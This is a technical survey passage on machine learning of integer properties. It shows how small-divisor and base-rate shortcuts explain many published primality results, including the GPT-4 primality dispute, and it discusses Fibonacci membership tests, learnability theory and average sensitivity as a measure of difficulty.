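Primality, like parity, has a short exact rule and no visible pattern in the digits. Unlike parity, it can be predicted better than chance with only part of the rule. A learner that has learned only that even numbers are almost never prime beats chance by a wide margin, and checking each further small divisor raises its score a little. Experimenters like this target because a network that found an unknown regularity in the primes would interest mathematicians. But small divisors could account for most of the high scores in published experiments, and some published scores are lower than checking for divisibility by 2 alone would achieve.

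### Base rate and raw accuracy

Of the integers up to one million, 78,498 are prime, or 7.85%. A learner that always answers "not prime" is therefore right 92% of the time. Primes become rarer as numbers grow: near n, about one integer in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. About 0.44% of 100-digit integers are prime, so always answering "not prime" is right 99.6% of the time for them.

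A classifier that has learned something about primality can have lower raw accuracy than one that always answers "not prime". Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, cite a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that reached 84% on numbers up to 9,999. Always answering "not prime" scores 87.7% in that range.

### How much small divisors reveal

Suppose a rule rejects every integer divisible by a prime in some small set and calls the rest prime. The share of integers that survive, s, is the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p in the set. For 2, 3, 5 and 7 it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 8/35, or 22.9%. The only primes that the rule rejects are the small primes themselves, which are too few to matter. If d is the share of primes among all integers, the rule rejects a fraction (1 − s)/(1 − d) of the non-primes. On a set with equal numbers of primes and non-primes,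 its accuracy is

1/2 + (1 − s) / (2(1 − d))

For the divisor 2 and d = 0.0785, this is 1/2 + 0.5/1.843, or 77%. The table gives results for other sets of divisors, using integers up to one million.

| The rule rejects multiples of | Non-primes rejected | Accuracy on a balanced set | Accuracy on all integers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54% | 77% | 58% |
| 2 and 5 | 65% | 83% | 68% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 80% | 90% | 81% |
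| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 84% | 92% | 85% |
| all primes below 30 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| all primes below 100 | 95% | 98% | 96% |

On all integers, a rule that tests ten divisors is only about as accurate as always answering "not prime". On a set balanced between primes and composites, the last decimal digit alone gives 83% accuracy, because it shows divisibility by 2 and 5. Every composite number up to one million has a prime factor below 1,000, so testing divisibility by all 168 primes below 1,000 would be an exact primality test.

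### Choosing the negatives

A common precaution is to use only negative examples that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as nearly all primes do. There are 400,000 integers up to one million with these endings, and 321,504 of them are not prime. About 133,333 of these non-primes (41%) are multiples of 3, so a rule that tests only for divisibility by 3 scores 71% on a balanced set. For 100-digit numbers it scores 67%, because primes are so rare that almost exactly a third of the negative examples are multiples of 3.

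A stronger precaution is to discard every composite with a prime factor below some bound. With a bound of 30, about 79,000 composites up to one million remain, almost as many as there are primes, so the set is nearly balanced without further sampling. Rules that test only divisors below 30 then score 50%. Testing divisibility by 31 gives 53%, and testing all the primes from 31 to 97 gives about 74%. Size is also a weak clue, because primes thin out faster than these composites. Calling every number below about 315,000 prime and the rest composite scores 53%. Pairing each prime with a composite of similar size removes this clue. For 100-digit numbers the bound can be much higher, and products of two 50-digit primes have no smaller prime factors.

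Generating such products carelessly can create a new shortcut, as may have happened in a related experiment. Blake (2023), in *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer*, gave a small network 426-bit products of two primes p and q and had it decide whether p/q was between 2 and 3. It scored 72% on new products, where Blake had expected it to do no better than chance, and he left open the possibility that the data were biased.

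The printed sampling code does contain a shortcut. It draws q from a lower range when p/q is at least 2, then discards any product that does not have exactly 426 bits. As a result, every positive example is below 1.5 × 2⁴²⁵, while about a third of the negatives are above it. Classifying products below about 1.32 × 2⁴²⁵ as positive gives 72% accuracy, the same as the network's. The leading bits are therefore enough to explain the result, without any information about the factors.

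### Trained models against these baselines

A high score on a handful of numbers can mean little. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes an early example, a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary) trained on 21 primes and 22 non-primes. Its inputs measured how closely each number was associated on the web with five words, including "prime" and "composite". The reported score was 18 out of 19, with 110 as the only error. But 91, which is 7 × 13, was labelled prime in the test set, so the correct score was 17. A rule based only on the last digit also gets 17 right, failing only on 91 and 49.

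*Deep-Learning the Landscape* (Yang-Hui He, 2017) used primes as a sanity check, and otherwise reported successes on problems from geometry and physics. The network received an index i and had to output the i-th prime. After training on the first 5,000 pairs, it was exactly right on five of them. Supplying all the preceding primes as input did not help. He expected the failure. The experiment does not test whether a network can recognise primes, because the output was a number rather than a yes/no label, and the score came from the training pairs, which the network had failed even to memorise.

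Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, nevertheless treat that 0.1% as a true positive rate (or recall), the share of primes that a classifier recognises. They compare it with their own results from XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on all 18-bit and 24-bit integers written in binary. Their tables give each outcome as a share of all test integers. At 18 bits, 2.96% are primes labelled correctly and 5.82% are primes labelled composite, so recall is 2.96/(2.96 + 5.82), or 34%.

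| Integers | Recall on primes | Recall on composites | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of "odd means prime" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 bits | 34% | 70% | 52% | 77% |
| 24 bits | 35% | 68% | 51% | 77% |

Recall rises slightly as numbers grow. Kolpakov and Rocke conclude that the true positive rate falls, but the figure that falls is the share of all integers that are correctly labelled primes, which shrinks because primes become rarer. The 52% score is more surprising, because the last bit was among the inputs and a decision tree can reach 77% with one split on it. A score so far below that points to a fault in the set-up and is weak evidence about primes.

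Lee and Kim's own network correctly classified 99.9% of the primes and 79.0% of the non-primes. It was trained on integers up to one million and tested on integers between one million and three million. Each integer n was represented by a single 1 in an array of 150 × 150 × 150 cells, and one of the three coordinates was n mod 150. Since 150 = 2 × 3 × 5², that coordinate determines whether n is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Rejecting only the multiples of these three primes would correctly classify 78.8% of the non-primes in the test range, almost the same share as the network.

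The match does not prove that the network used this rule, but other results also fit it. Recall was almost the same whether errors on primes counted 7 or 25 times as much as errors on non-primes, as expected if the network had divided the remainders into "never prime" and "sometimes prime". Its error rate was highest on products of two primes (71%) and fell to 1.5% on products of five, which are much more likely to include a 2, 3 or 5. The rule predicts a somewhat lower error rate on products of two primes, about 61%.

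Lee and Kim argue that the network was not using anything like the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime in turn. The network did equally well without training numbers below 10,000, and only slightly worse when trained on numbers up to 100,000, whose composites all have a factor below 317. But a learner can discover which remainders modulo 150 never belong to a prime without small primes or large factors in its training data. These experiments are therefore evidence against a full sieve, but not against the three-divisor shortcut.

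Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences*, used pictures instead of digits. In an Ulam spiral, the integers wind outwards from the centre of a grid, and primes appear as white cells. An image network received 30% of the cells in a block and had to fill in the rest. Its accuracy was 85–91%, but Dodgson and colleagues point out that an entirely black picture would score 94–96%. The network's recall on primes was 25–52%.

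They conclude that primes near 500 million contain more learnable order than those below 25 million, because training on the higher range gave better accuracy. Balanced accuracy reverses this ranking. On test blocks from the highest range, the network trained on the highest range identified 26% of the primes and 94% of the composites, which averages 60%. The network trained on the lowest range identified 50% and 88%, which averages 69%. Its raw accuracy was lower only because it answered "prime" more often. Both networks did worse than marking every odd number as prime, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 76%. This rule is visible in an Ulam spiral, where odd and even numbers alternate like the colours of a chessboard.

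Singhal and colleagues chose their data more carefully, using balanced sets in which all negatives ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9. On 100-digit numbers, language models with one to two billion weights, trained from scratch or fine-tuned on 200 examples, scored between 53% and 59%. The best result at any length was 63%. A smaller transformer trained on 100,000 examples fitted all of them but scored only about 60% on new numbers.

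Testing only for divisibility by 3 would score 67% if the negatives were otherwise random, and all these scores are below that. The networks are unlikely to have partly learned this rule, because it depends on all 100 digits, much as parity does. XGBoost scored 61.8% on the same target from 200 examples, which is too few for a tree method to find such a rule. The primes and composites probably also differed in some simpler way, such as how often each last digit occurred.

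### The Möbius function

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. Its square, μ²(n), is a yes/no target that is 1 exactly when n is squarefree (divisible by no square larger than 1). About 60.8% of integers are squarefree. *Studying number theory with deep learning* cites the observation that a network given n itself gradually learns to classify multiples of 4, 9 and 25 as not squarefree, which gives an accuracy of 96.7%.

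The study replaced n with its remainders modulo the first 100 primes to look for a less obvious pattern. The remainder modulo 2 shows whether n is even, but not whether 4 divides it. Transformers trained on 1.8 million integers still predicted μ² with 70.6% accuracy, and the remainders modulo 2 and 3 alone were enough for 70.1%.

Divisibility by small primes again explains this. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so an even number is only half as likely to be squarefree as an odd one (40.5% versus 81.1%). Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. The best rule based on divisibility by the first 25 primes raises this only to 70.34%.

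Control experiments ruled out the more impressive explanation that the network was reconstructing n from its remainders. Transformers could not predict n mod 4 well from the same input, and they predicted μ² no better than chance when given remainders modulo the second hundred primes instead of the first.

No model could distinguish μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1. For squarefree numbers this is a parity problem, so finding only some of the factors does not help. The study ends with a challenge to distinguish the two values with more than 51% accuracy, using inputs that a computer can calculate quickly.

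### GPT-4's apparent loss of skill

In July 2023, a primality test set off a public dispute about whether commercial language models were getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right on 97.6% and the June version on 2.4%. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, reported GPT-4's drop in accuracy for *Fortune*.

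The reply *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" 0%. The critics therefore tested 500 composites from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000, each a product of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. On primes and composites together, all four models did about equally badly. In some answers, the models listed every divisor to check and then gave a result without doing any division.

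Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to the test, drawn at random from the same range. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or 5, so a rule based on the last digit would also score 84%, and the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. If the March version was still right on 97.6% of the primes, it was right on about 70% of the composites, close to the 67% that the last-digit rule gets.

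The results on the two sets of composites are therefore consistent. The March version could have been rejecting numbers with an obvious factor and calling the rest prime, while the June version rejected nearly everything. The answers did change between versions, which could break software that relied on them. But neither test showed that the March version could test for primality, so neither showed that the June version had lost that ability.

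### Later tests of language models

In *Large Language Models in Numberland*, Rahman (2025) asked five chat models 25 hand-picked primality questions about numbers of up to 54 digits, three times each, around the start of 2025. OpenAI's o1 did clearly better than the others. The models generally struggled with large primes, except for famous ones of the form 2ᵖ − 1, known as Mersenne primes. They also often called 2²⁷ − 1 and 2²⁹ − 1 prime. A small-divisor test would have caught the first, which is divisible by 7, but the smallest factor of the second is 233. The models seem to have used resemblance to well-known primes as another shortcut.

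Singhal and colleagues gave models a harder version of the task, in which they had to work out the target from 200 labelled examples and then label new 100-digit numbers directly. GPT-5-Thinking scored 55% without tools and 62% with them, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 52% with tools. When the two models, with tools, wrote a program instead, it labelled every test number correctly. An inability to test for primality therefore does not explain their failure at direct labelling.

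### Whether the primes are algorithmically random

Kolpakov and Rocke offer a theoretical reason for the poor results. They write the primes up to N as a string of N bits, with a 1 at each prime position, and argue that for large N this string is almost certainly incompressible. If so, no program much shorter than N bits could print it, and no learner could predict it from examples.

One line of Python, about 80 characters or 640 bits long, can print all one million primality labels for N = 1,000,000 by trying every possible divisor. A larger N only adds a few digits to the program. Even without number theory, the labels can be compressed because only 7.85% of them are ones. Such a string carries at most 0.40 bits of information per position, so one million labels fit into about 400,000 bits.

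The argument fails because it treats the primes as independent random draws and then applies a theorem about coding random sequences. Kolpakov and Rocke partly concede this, noting that a machine can list the primes, and they estimate the complexity of the primes up to 2ᴺ at slightly less than N bits. They regard this as close enough to the original claim, since N − log₂ N is nearly N. But the string that marks which integers up to 2ᴺ are prime has 2ᴺ bits. For N = 20, that is more than a million bits, which by their estimate can be described in roughly 20 bits plus a fixed program.

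The small-divisor shortcut also contradicts the conclusion about prediction. In a random string, ones would be equally common at even and odd positions, so rejecting the even positions could not give a score of 77%. A weaker claim is more plausible: once a learner has used the small divisors, the remaining labels may look random to any method that cannot carry out a long calculation. The failure to tell μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 is consistent with this.

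### What simple machines cannot compute

Finite automata cannot recognise the primes, and Hartmanis and Shank proved in *On the Recognition of Primes by Automata* (1968) that they still cannot with a stack, a memory that gives access only to the most recently stored item. Allender, Saks and Shparlinski proved in *A Lower Bound for Primality* (2001) that no family of circuits with a fixed number of layers recognises the primes in binary at every length, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a count of ones modulo a fixed prime. If that prime is 2, a single gate computes the parity of the whole input, so primality is harder than parity for these circuits.

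Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena showed in *PRIMES Is in P* (2004) that a computer can decide primality exactly in a number of steps bounded by a power of the number of digits, so neither kind of limit comes from a lack of fast algorithms.

The limits on automata and circuits concern exact recognition at every length, so a machine that cannot recognise the primes can still score well on a test. An automaton with 210 states can reject every multiple of 2, 3, 5 and 7 by tracking the remainder modulo 210. On very long numbers, almost none of which are prime, its balanced accuracy is 1 − s/2, or 89%, where s is the share of numbers it accepts. Testing all primes below 100 raises this to 94%. Accuracy then improves slowly, because s shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln B when the rule tests all primes up to B. Reaching 99% on such numbers would require testing every prime up to about 1.5 trillion.

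## Membership in the Fibonacci numbers and other integer sequences

Fibonacci numbers become rare so quickly that a learner can store every one in the domain, whereas primes remain common enough to supply new test cases among longer integers. For a sequence this sparse, a lookup table can be correct on the whole domain, including the integers reserved for testing.

### Two exact tests

The most direct test of whether x is a Fibonacci number starts from 0 and 1 and keeps adding the last two numbers until the result reaches or passes x. This produces 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, which shows that 55 is a Fibonacci number and 56 is not. *Effectively calculable quantum mechanics* (2015) describes this as the brute-force method, but it is quick. The numbers grow by a factor of about 1.618 per step, so a 64-bit integer needs fewer than 100 additions.

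Another test for Fibonacci numbers does not require generating the sequence. A positive integer x is a Fibonacci number exactly when 5x² + 4 or 5x² − 4 is a perfect square. For x = 55, 5x² + 4 is 15,129, which is 123², so 55 is a Fibonacci number. For x = 56, the two values are 15,684 and 15,676. Both lie between 125² = 15,625 and 126² = 15,876, so neither is a square and 56 is not a Fibonacci number.

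A program that labels data this way should use exact integers. Standard 64-bit floating point can represent every whole number only up to 2⁵³, and 5x² exceeds that limit once x passes about 42 million. Above the limit, rounding can make the test accept a non-member.

### A list of 24 numbers

The table counts the members of four sequences among all integers of a given length, starting from 0.

| Sequence | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
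| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of two | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 13 | 24 | 47 | 93 |
| Squares | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Primes | 54 | 6,542 | 203 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |

At 16 bits, only 24 of the 65,536 integers are Fibonacci numbers, so a learner that always answers "not Fibonacci" is 99.96% accurate. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, but balanced accuracy can also overstate how well a learner does. A learner that is right on 99% of members and 99% of non-members accepts about 655 non-members along with about 24 members, so only 3.5% of the integers it accepts are Fibonacci numbers.

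A list of the Fibonacci numbers solves the task perfectly, which is a more serious problem. The 24 members in the 16-bit range take 48 bytes at 16 bits each, and a Python function that runs the recurrence takes about 50 characters. A network can hold the list with one hidden unit per member. Each unit has a weight of 1 on every bit that is 1 in its member, −1 on every other bit, and a threshold just below the member's number of ones, so it activates only for that integer. With 24 such units the network classifies every 16-bit integer correctly, and 93 units are enough for 64-bit integers.

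A worked example in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives an even smaller solution, a network with 13 parameters that correctly identifies which of the 16 four-bit integers are Fibonacci numbers. The example is meant to show that very coarse weights can be enough, and the network was trained on all 16 integers. In the version with four-bit weights, one hidden unit turns on for 4, 6, 7, 12, 14 and 15, and the other turns on for 9, 10, 11 and 15. The network answers "Fibonacci" when both are off, without ever adding consecutive Fibonacci numbers.

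When there are only seven inputs, even a search through bacterial genes can find one that separates the Fibonacci numbers from the rest. In *Bacterial Gene Regulatory Neural Network as a Biocomputing Library of Mathematical Solvers*, Ratwatte, Somathilaka and colleagues (2025) used seven chemical mixtures to represent the integers 1 to 7 and measured gene activity in *E. coli*. They looked for a gene whose activity was above a threshold for the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3 and 5 and below it for 4, 6 and 7. They found one, and another that did the same for the primes.

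Seven inputs can be labelled in only 128 ways, and the bacterium has more than 4,000 genes. If a coin toss decided whether each gene was above or below its threshold for each input, about 30 genes would match any given labelling in a single measurement. Ratwatte and colleagues required a match in two replicates, which guards against measurement noise but not against coincidence. The mixture for 5 also has no arithmetic relation to the mixtures for 2 and 3, so the gene's response cannot generalise to 8.

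Holding out some members of the sequence leaves very few to test on. If an experimenter trains on 18 of the 24 Fibonacci numbers that fit in 16 bits and tests on the other six, each of the six accounts for about 17 percentage points of recall, and there are no more members of that length to check a doubtful result.

### Remedies and what they cost

Oversampling members until they make up half of the training examples removes the advantage of always answering "no" but adds no new members. As with Repeat 01, each member then appears hundreds of times in a set of 10,000 examples, which is close to ideal for memorising it. Size also becomes a strong clue, because calling every number up to 6,765 a Fibonacci number gives a balanced accuracy of 87%.

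Near-miss negatives, such as 54 and 56 for 55, remove size as a clue but can introduce parity as another. Fibonacci numbers follow the pattern even, odd, odd, so two thirds of them are odd. Their immediate neighbours have the opposite parity, so two thirds of those are even. If all the negatives are immediate neighbours, calling every odd number a Fibonacci number scores 67%. Using negatives at a distance of 2, which have the same parity as the member, removes this clue.

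Fibonacci numbers also never leave a remainder of 4 or 6 modulo 8, so none ends in 100 or 110 in binary, and they never leave 4, 6, 7 or 9 modulo 11. Rejecting only numbers with these remainders gives a balanced accuracy of 76% against random negatives. A learner can therefore find true patterns in the sequence without learning the rule for membership, just as it can learn to check for small divisors without learning to identify primes.

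The near misses should also go into the same part of the split as the sequence member they are close to. If 54 and 56 are in the training set with the label 0 and 55 is held out, any learner that assigns similar labels to similar inputs will label 55 as 0 too.

Testing only on Fibonacci numbers larger than those in training stops a learner from passing by memorising a list. A learner trained on 16-bit integers can be tested on the 69 other Fibonacci numbers below 2⁶⁴, but this sample is so small that the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of six percentage points. Each extra bit adds about 1.44 Fibonacci numbers, so extending the range to 1,000 bits would supply about 1,400. At that length, a learner that has the right rule may still fail because it cannot reliably add 300-digit numbers. A network with a fixed number of inputs has the further problem that its upper bits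 never varied in training.

Varying the starting values gives many positive examples without long inputs. The learner receives three numbers, a, b and x, and must decide whether x occurs in the sequence that starts a, b, a + b. Starting from 2 and 1 gives the Lucas numbers (2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, 47, 76 and so on), so 76 is a member and 55 is not. Starting values from 1 to 100 give 10,000 pairs, too many to cover with a short list of members. Starting from 3 and 4 continues the Lucas numbers, so that pair belongs on the same side of the split as 2 and 1, and the same applies to other pairs related in this way. Varying the starting values also changes the task, because the learner no longer has to work out where the sequence begins. It is probably the best of the remedies for testing whether the learner can apply the addition rule.

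The simplest change is to use a sequence denser than the Fibonacci numbers, such as the squares. There are 256 squares at 16 bits, enough to train on 192 and test on 64. But every square ends in 0000, 0001, 0100 or 1001 in binary, so checking only the last four bits gives a balanced accuracy of 88% against random negatives. A favourable notation can also make any of these tests trivial. In Zeckendorf notation, for example, a number is a Fibonacci number exactly when it contains a single 1.

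### Why a few members never fix the sequence

Even a learner that reasons perfectly cannot deduce a sequence from finitely many of its members. *FACT* (Belcak, Schenker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The next term is 8 if these are Fibonacci numbers, and 9 if they count the possible alkanes, a family of hydrocarbon molecules, by number of carbon atoms. Any continuation fits some polynomial. Membership tests have the same problem, because a rule that accepts only the Fibonacci numbers up to 65,535 gives the same answer as the full sequence for every 16-bit integer.

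This happens with real sequences too. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, took 20,000 entries from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue, and fitted recurrences to longer and longer openings of each. The recurrences could relate a term to as many as six earlier ones, with coefficients that might depend on position. Of the 4,667 sequences that fitted one at some stage, 1,887, or 40%, fitted none by the 30th term. (The abstract puts this at 90%, but that is the share of the 1,887 that had at least 40 terms on record and still fitted nothing.)

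E. Mark Gold asked in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) whether a learner could eventually identify a set from its members. In Gold's model, the learner sees an endless stream of members, in which every member appears at least once, and guesses the set after each one. It identifies the set in the limit if its guesses settle permanently on the right answer.

Suppose a learner could identify, from members alone, the set of positive Fibonacci numbers and every finite subset of it. If it is shown only 1, repeatedly, it must eventually guess {1}, because 1 might be the only member. It is then shown 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. This stream lists every positive Fibonacci number, yet the learner keeps changing its guess forever. So no learner can identify both the infinite set and all its finite subsets from members alone.

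A learner that also sees labelled non-members can eventually find the right rule, provided a program can list the candidate rules and check any integer against each. The learner always guesses the first rule on the list that fits every example so far, and counterexamples eventually eliminate each wrong rule ahead of the right one. However, the learner never knows that it has finished, and no 16-bit integer is a counterexample to a rule that just lists the 24 Fibonacci numbers in that range.

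The examples in Gold's stream may come in any order, even an unhelpful one. Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, from *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning* (1999), assumes instead that the examples are chosen at random. People see a few numbers from 1 to 100 that satisfy a hidden rule and judge which other numbers satisfy it. After seeing only 16, their guesses vary widely, but after 16, 8, 2 and 64, they mostly settle on powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four.

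Tenenbaum's explanation is the size principle. If the examples are random draws from a set h, the probability of n particular draws is

(1/|h|)ⁿ if they all belong to h, and 0 otherwise

where |h| is the number of members. Smaller sets that fit therefore gain with every example. Take the draws 5, 13 and 55.

| Hypothesis | Members from 1 to 100 | Probability of the three draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
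| All numbers | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only 5, 13 and 55 | 3 | 1 in 27 |

Suppose "odd numbers" starts out 50 times as plausible as "Fibonacci numbers". Each draw shifts the odds by a factor of five towards the Fibonacci numbers. The odds are 10 to 1 for the odd numbers after one draw, 2 to 1 for the odd numbers after two, and 2.5 to 1 for the Fibonacci numbers after three.

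The last row is the lookup table, which the size principle favours over the Fibonacci numbers by a factor of 37. Only the prior plausibilities can offset this advantage. There are 161,700 sets of three numbers from 1 to 100. If all these sets combined are as plausible as the Fibonacci rule, and each set is as plausible as any other, the odds after the three draws are about 4,400 to 1 in favour of the rule over the lookup table.

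The principle also depends on how the experimenter samples. If the experimenter picks the integers first and then labels them, every rule that fits the labels gives them probability 1, however many integers satisfy the rule.

### Predicting the next term

Most research on integer sequences concerns predicting terms rather than testing membership, and the two tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A learner given the Fibonacci numbers 21 and 34 only has to add them to get the next term, and their order is a large hint. It has no neighbouring terms to work from when it must decide whether 55 is a Fibonacci number.

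The benchmark of Belcak and colleagues contains more than 3.6 million sequences, about 341,000 of them from the OEIS and the rest generated from random formulas. Models train only on the generated sequences. The five tasks are classifying a sequence, finding similar ones, judging whether one stretch of terms continues another, predicting the next term, and filling in hidden terms. On the third task, which has a yes/no answer and balanced classes, a recurrent network scored 98.4% on generated sequences and 86.9% on the OEIS. A transformer scored 93.8% and 73.6%, and a convolutional network (which applies the same small filter at every position) scored 90.0% and 55.1%. Some of what the models learned was evidently specific to the formula generator.

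For next-term prediction, the benchmark measures the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and correct terms. The best error on OEIS sequences was 0.578, a typical miss by a factor of about 1.8 if the logarithms are natural. This measure cannot show whether a model has learned an exact rule. For example, a model could multiply the last Fibonacci number by 1.6 instead of adding the last two. It would predict 54.4 after 34, where the correct term is 55, and its later predictions would also be about 1% too low.

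*IntSeqBERT* (Nakasho, 2026) measured how close a model's predictions were and how often they were exactly right on 274,705 OEIS sequences. The model receives each term as a logarithm together with its remainders modulo 2 to 101. It predicts the same quantities for a missing term, and a separate program looks for an integer that fits them. The predicted size was within a factor of 3.2 of the truth for 95.9% of hidden terms, but only 19.1% of final terms were exactly right. An ordinary transformer got 2.6% right, though its vocabulary stopped at 19,999, so it could not have produced most large answers. Nakasho's model was right on 68% of final terms below 100, 21% of those from 100 to 100,000, and 0.3% of those from 100,000 to 10²⁰. These figures may be somewhat high because, as Nakasho notes, the random split can put related sequences, such as the Fibonacci and Lucas numbers, on opposite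 sides.

In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) replaced each integer with a tree that shows the shape of its factorisation but not the primes themselves. The root has one branch per prime factor, and the exponents branch in the same way. The numbers 6, 10, 14 and 15 share one tree, and all primes share another, so predicting a term can amount to a test of primality. The team trained a transformer with 87 million weights on text from the first 10¹¹ integers, then had it continue the sequence. It got about 40% of the trees right, against just under 10% for a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences.

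That baseline is weak, because always giving the most common tree would score about 20%. That tree belongs to products of three different primes, which make up roughly a fifth of the integers near 10¹¹. The transformer found about 30% of the primes, and about 30% of its "prime" answers were right. Calling every number prime unless it is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7 would find all the primes, with 17% of the "prime" answers right. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two shares, is about 0.3 for both methods. Since the text contains no numbers, the transformer had to infer remainders on division by small numbers from the preceding trees, which is a real achievement but doesn't require more than small divisors.

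Accuracy stayed near 40% on integers around 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The mixture of trees changes very little over that range, so local periodic patterns would carry over. The transformer also gave a low probability to runs of four or more integers with no repeated prime factor, which are impossible because one of any four consecutive integers is a multiple of 4. Breccia and colleagues claim only that this is a statistical signature of the constraint, and a pattern that repeats every four places could produce it.

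A language model may also have seen the sequence itself in its training data. Ganeshan gave three older models the first 20 terms of OEIS sequences that obey a recurrence, and asked each model for the next three terms and whether it recognised the sequence.

| Model | Right when it reported recognition | Right when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
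| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Ganeshan concludes that benchmarks drawn from the OEIS substantially measure memorisation. The Llama results fit this conclusion well, but GPT-4o did no better on sequences it labelled as familiar, and such labels are not reliable evidence of what was in a model's training data. Changing the starting values would make a cleaner test. Ganeshan's recurrence-fitting method needs seven terms to identify the Fibonacci rule whether the sequence starts 0, 1 or 0, 10¹², so new values leave the rule just as easy to infer but make the terms much less likely to have appeared in training data.

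## Comparing difficulty by sensitivity, circuits and measured learning

The targets in the preceding sections have different base rates and different shortcuts, so a score of 60% on primality does not mean the same as 60% on parity. Theorists can rank targets without training a model, either by how often flipping one bit changes the label or by how simple a machine can compute the target. Both rankings are wrong for some of these targets. Experiments can also rank targets, but the results can change with the training set-up.

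### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a target f at a string x is the number of single-bit flips that change the label of x. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. To calculate it, one can count the pairs of strings that differ in one bit and have different labels. Each pair contributes twice, once from each string, so

average sensitivity = 2 × (number of such pairs) / 2ⁿ

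Flipping any bit changes full parity, so its average sensitivity on 16-bit strings is 16. The majority label changes only between strings with eight ones and strings with nine. There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 strings with eight ones, and flipping any of the eight zeros in each gives a string with nine. That makes 102,960 pairs. Each pair counts once for each of its two strings, so the average sensitivity over all 65,536 strings is 205,920/65,536, or about 3.14.

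Primality has an average sensitivity of at most 3.19, because each of the 6,542 primes has 16 neighbours, which gives at most 104,672 pairs with different labels. The true value is lower because some flips turn one prime into another, such as 101 (5) into 111 (7). The same argument for the 24 Fibonacci numbers gives at most 384 pairs and an average sensitivity of at most 0.012.

| Target | Average sensitivity at 16 bits | For long strings of n bits |
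| --- | --- | --- |
| Full parity | 16 | n |
| Sparse parity on k bits | k | k |
| Majority | 3.14 | about 0.8√n |
| Primality | at most 3.19 | at most about 2.9 |
| Fibonacci membership | at most 0.012 | approaches 0 |
| All bits are ones | 0.0005 | approaches 0 |

Average sensitivity clearly separates parity from majority. It also correctly separates parity from even pairs, which resembles parity but depends only on the first and last symbols and therefore has an average sensitivity of 2.

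Average sensitivity does not reliably separate majority from primality. At 16 bits, the upper bound for primality is almost the same as the value for majority. As n grows, each integer has more neighbours (integers that differ from it in one bit), but primes become rarer, with about one integer in 0.69n prime near 2ⁿ. These effects cancel, so the bound for primality levels off while the value for majority keeps rising. At 100 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of 8.0 and primality at most 2.9. Primality is therefore the easier target by this measure, yet networks that easily learn majority stay near 60% accuracy on balanced sets of 100-digit integers.

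Primality moves to the other extreme when we take the maximum sensitivity over all strings instead of the average. *A remark on primality testing and decimal expansions* (Tao, 2008) showed that for large enough n, some n-bit integer changes its label whichever bit is flipped. The maximum for primality is therefore n, the same as for parity, compared with about n/2 for majority.

Fibonacci membership has a tiny average sensitivity because the target is almost constant. Flipping one bit of a member produces a non-member in 366 of 384 cases, an average of 15.25 per member. If members and non-members count equally, as in a balanced data set, the average sensitivity rises to 7.6, compared with 3.3 for majority.

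This correction can make an easy target look hard. In a balanced set for "all bits are ones", half of the examples are the all-ones string, where flipping any bit changes the label. The corrected average is therefore at least n/2, so it grows in proportion to n, as it does for parity. But small transformers learn this target easily and generalise to longer strings. Average sensitivity predicts the difficulty of rare targets poorly, with or without the correction.

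### Circuits, star-free languages and counting programs

Complexity theory classifies targets by which machines can compute them at every length. The class AC⁰ contains the targets that can be computed by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates bounded by a power of the input length n. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. "All bits are ones" is in AC⁰ because one AND gate computes it, but parity and majority are outside the class.

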